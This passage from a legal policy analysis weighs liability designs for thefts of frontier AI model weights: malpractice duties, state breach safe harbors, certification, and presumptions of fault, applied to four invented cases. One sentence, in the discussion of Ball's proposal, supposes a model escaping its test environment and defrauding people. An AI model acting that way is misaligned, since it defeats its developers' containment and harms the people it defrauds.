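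*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), a student note, proposes that software developers owe a duty similar to a doctor's or lawyer's duty to avoid malpractice. Customers cannot inspect the code or judge how carefully the company wrote it, so they could sue if the work fell below professional standards. Only they and a narrow group of others close to the contract could do so. Expert witnesses would usually have to establish what careful professionals do.

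Musser's note mainly criticizes liability that depends on whether hackers exploited a flaw. It compares two incidents that each cost roughly $10 billion. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company that almost certainly could not have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by releasing an update that it appears to have rushed. Most proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker was involved in the CrowdStrike crash.

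Musser's limit would exclude most victims of a stolen model, since they have no contract with its developer. Musser accepts that any rule against ruinous liability leaves some people without a remedy. But the argument concerns financial loss, and the ordinary duty to avoid physical injury extends to strangers. A stranger injured by criminals using a stolen model might therefore still have a negligence claim, though one who was only defrauded probably would not. Professional custom is also a less reliable guide when only a handful of companies do the work. If all of them guard their weights poorly, a developer could follow the custom and still have poor security, although Musser notes that juries can reject a custom in exceptional cases.

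### State safe harbors for data breaches

Several states already reward companies for good security. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) compares their laws, four of which are listed below with their effective dates.

| State | What the company must show | What it is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | It keeps and follows a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | Tort claims that poor security led to a data breach |
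| Iowa (2023) | Much the same as in Ohio | Much the same as in Ohio |
| Texas (2025) | It has fewer than 250 employees and a program that conforms to a recognized framework | Exemplary damages, which punish the company, but not compensation for losses |
| Oklahoma (2026) | It used "reasonable safeguards" and gave the required notice of the breach | Civil penalties, and liability in civil suits under the state's breach-notification act |

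Ohio's safe harbor law was the first. *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, lets a company choose among several frameworks and scale its program to its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to comply with the new version.

The company has to prove that it qualifies, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act*. That may be difficult, because many of the frameworks have no standard certification, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. Small differences in wording could also matter. An Ohio company must "comply" with its program, whereas a similar Utah law requires only that it "reasonably complies", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If one research team forgot about a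 copy of the data, the company might lose its defense in Ohio but keep it in Utah.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that the law lets companies avoid compensating victims and encourages a race to the bottom. Tennessee and Nebraska require even less of companies. They protect a company from class actions over a cyber incident, even if it has no security program, unless its conduct was at least grossly negligent.

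Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, argues for improving cybersecurity through incentives of this kind. Nobody appears to have measured whether the state laws reduce breaches. The nearest evidence is Kesari's finding that giving people a right to sue under breach-notification laws had only a small effect on reports of identity theft, while requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced those reports by about 10%. If the threat of a lawsuit does little to improve security, protection from lawsuits is probably a weak reward. It is still stronger than HIPAA's credit for recognized practices, which does not rule out a fine.

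Ohio's safe harbor would not apply to a theft of model weights alone, because the statute defines a data breach in terms of information about individuals. A legislature could write a similar safe harbor for weights, but it would need a different framework from those on Ohio's list, which are general security standards. The standard written for SL5 is still a draft.

### Certification in exchange for protection

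*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much broader safe harbor for AI developers. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these organizations and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

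Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company that carried the call, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in almost any way. But a power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. A theft from poorly guarded storage is more like the fire than the phone call, because the developer controlled the equipment that failed. Ball would also keep a developer liable if its model escaped from a test environment and defrauded people.

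The proposal doesn't specify whether the protection would cover misuse by a thief. Ball's outline refers to "misuse by others", which would include a thief, but other passages refer to misuse by customers or users. The outcome of Case D, where someone uses stolen weights to injure people, depends on which reading applies. If the protection covers misuse by thieves, the victims recover nothing from a certified developer that was merely careless.

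Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. This threat is less credible in a small industry, since the commission might hesitate to expose three leading developers to lawsuits because of a fourth's failure.

In one of the milder versions Ball offers, full protection might apply only to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the victims could try to prove otherwise. US law already gives a similar presumption to the makers of certified anti-terrorism products, according to Bambauer and Teplinsky. This version suits weight theft better because developers would still fear liability for the largest harms.

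### Starting with principles and adding rules

Every combined design needs someone to decide which controls count. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier AI safe and secure, and closely supervise how developers apply them. As regulators gained expertise, they would replace more of the principles with specific rules. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

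Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

Encryption and two-person approval are well-understood ways to protect model weights, so a legislature could require them now. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements can be rules from the start. Defenses against attacks by leading states are still developing, so a broad duty to adopt the best available protection would probably work better for them.

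However, the change from principles to rules might never happen. HHS's more specific version of the HIPAA Security Rule, for example, is still only a proposal. Developers comfortable with a vague duty would have reason to delay the change. A statute could set a deadline for the regulator to either turn each principle into rules or publish its reasons for waiting.

### A presumption of fault after a theft

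A legislature could also shift the burden of proof to the developer. After a theft of model weights, a court would presume that the developer was negligent and make it pay damages unless it proved that the required controls were working or that the theft would have happened even with the missing one in place. EU data protection law already puts a similar burden on companies that lose personal data.

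Shifting the burden of proof to the developer lets the state use a smaller fine. In the earlier worked example, a $250 million security program cut the annual risk of theft from 10% to 2%, and one theft in five was discovered. The law had to make the program worth another $170 million a year to the developer. Suppose the state has to prove carelessness and succeeds in only half of the discovered thefts from developers without the program. The fine would have to be $17 billion to make the program worth buying. If the developer has to prove its care instead, and always can when it has the program, a fine of $8.5 billion is enough.

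Adding a process-based penalty further reduces the fine needed for a theft. A fine of $1 million a day for lacking the program, with a 30% chance of detection, has an expected value of about $110 million a year. The fine for a theft then has to provide only the remaining $60 million, so it can fall to about $3 billion.

The presumption would also give a careful developer a reason to have its investigators write everything down. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers now often discourage this.

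A careless developer has even more reason than a careful one not to look for a theft, because it expects to lose in court if anyone discovers one. A statute could require logs and also limit the defense to developers that report a theft promptly.

The most serious objection, as with the European rule, is that a developer with good security could lose the case because an intruder erased the evidence. The statute could let the developer rely on evidence the intruder could not reach, such as an auditor's earlier findings. That would protect a developer whose controls an auditor had recently tested, but it would also encourage spending on paperwork that does little for security.

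### The four cases under three combined designs

The next table applies three of these designs to the four invented cases. The first column adapts Dempsey's scheme to stored weights. The second assumes Ball's protection covers misuse by thieves and the developer is certified. The third assumes the state can fine a developer after a theft and injured people can use the same presumption in court.

| Case | Forbidden flaws and a safe harbor (Dempsey) | Certification and protection from suits (Ball) | Presumption of fault |
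|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** A required control is missing and nothing happens | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing, but could lose its certificate if an auditor finds the gap | Developer pays nothing |
| **B:** Controls are sound and a state steals the weights | Developer pays nothing; if someone is hurt later, it must prove it followed sound practices | Developer pays nothing | State must prove the theft; developer pays unless it proves its controls were working |
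| **C:** A required control is missing and a theft goes unnoticed for a year | Developer pays nothing until someone is hurt | Developer pays nothing, but could lose its certificate | State must prove the theft once someone finds it; developer pays unless it proves the gap made no difference |
| **D:** Someone uses stolen weights to injure people | Victims must prove that a forbidden flaw led to their injuries; for other flaws, developer can escape by proving sound practices | Victims bear the loss unless they prove at least gross negligence | Victims must prove that the stolen copy injured them; developer pays unless it proves its controls were working |
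| **What the developer is led to do** | Remove the listed flaws first and document its practices | Keep its certificate and avoid obvious recklessness | Keep its controls working and its records safe, but perhaps avoid looking for thefts |

None of the three designs makes the developer pay in Case A. A legislator who wants developers to close gaps before a thief finds them still has to add inspections and a fine for missing controls. The fine would also apply in Case C.

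Under all three designs, the victims in Case D must still connect their injuries to the stolen copy. A presumption about the developer's care does not help a victim who cannot show which model the criminal used. A legislature could also presume that the criminal used the stolen copy, but a developer might then have to pay for attacks carried out with a competitor's model.

### When sound controls fail

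Case B is the hardest to settle, because the developer did what the law required and a state stole the weights anyway. Excusing the developer seems fair. Linkos probably could not have stopped the NotPetya hackers, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 security unattainable. If a developer could not have prevented the theft, a fine would work only as a charge for possessing dangerous weights.

But the legal standard determines which controls count as "sound". If the law requires only enough security to stop criminals, state attackers will usually succeed, and the developer will always have an excuse. A complete safe harbor would also give the developer in the earlier example no reason to spend another $50 million a year to cut its risk from 2% to 1%, since this would reduce its own losses by only $10 million.

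The state could impose a charge on even a careful developer after each theft. To justify the extra $50 million, the charge would have to be worth $40 million a year. If only one theft in five is discovered, the charge would have to be $20 billion per discovered theft, twice the harm the theft does to other people. Few legislatures would impose that on a company that had followed every rule, and Musser's worries about ruinous liability would fully apply.

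Raising the standard regularly is more practical. A statute could borrow Ohio's one-year deadline, so that a developer would lose its defense if it did not meet a new version of the weight-security standard within a year. The regulator could use simulated attacks to find where the standard was too low. The developer would still have its defense in Case B, but would have to do more each year to qualify for it.

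The defense should depend on the developer's controls, not on who stole the weights. Investigators may never identify the thief, and every developer that lost its weights would have a reason to blame a foreign government. Even if hackers working for a state were responsible, their skill would not excuse a developer that had left an unencrypted copy on a forgotten server.

If the developer is excused, people later hurt by the stolen model have nobody to compensate them. The Price-Anderson Act addresses a similar problem in nuclear power. Musser explains that reactor operators must buy as much insurance as they can get and may not contest fault after an accident. If the insurance runs out, every operator pays an equal share of a further sum, and the government covers the rest. Musser thinks the software industry is too varied for such a system, but that objection is weaker for a few frontier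 developers with similar products. Sharing the cost would also give each developer a reason to press the others to improve their security. However, careful developers would help pay for harm caused by careless ones, and taxpayers would cover whatever losses remained.

Compensation after a theft would not recover the weights. If no available security can keep a determined state from stealing a particular model, the only remaining way to prevent the theft is to delay training the model. A statute could require developers to reach a higher level of security before training a more dangerous model, and fine any developer that started early. This penalty would be process-based and would apply before the weights existed.
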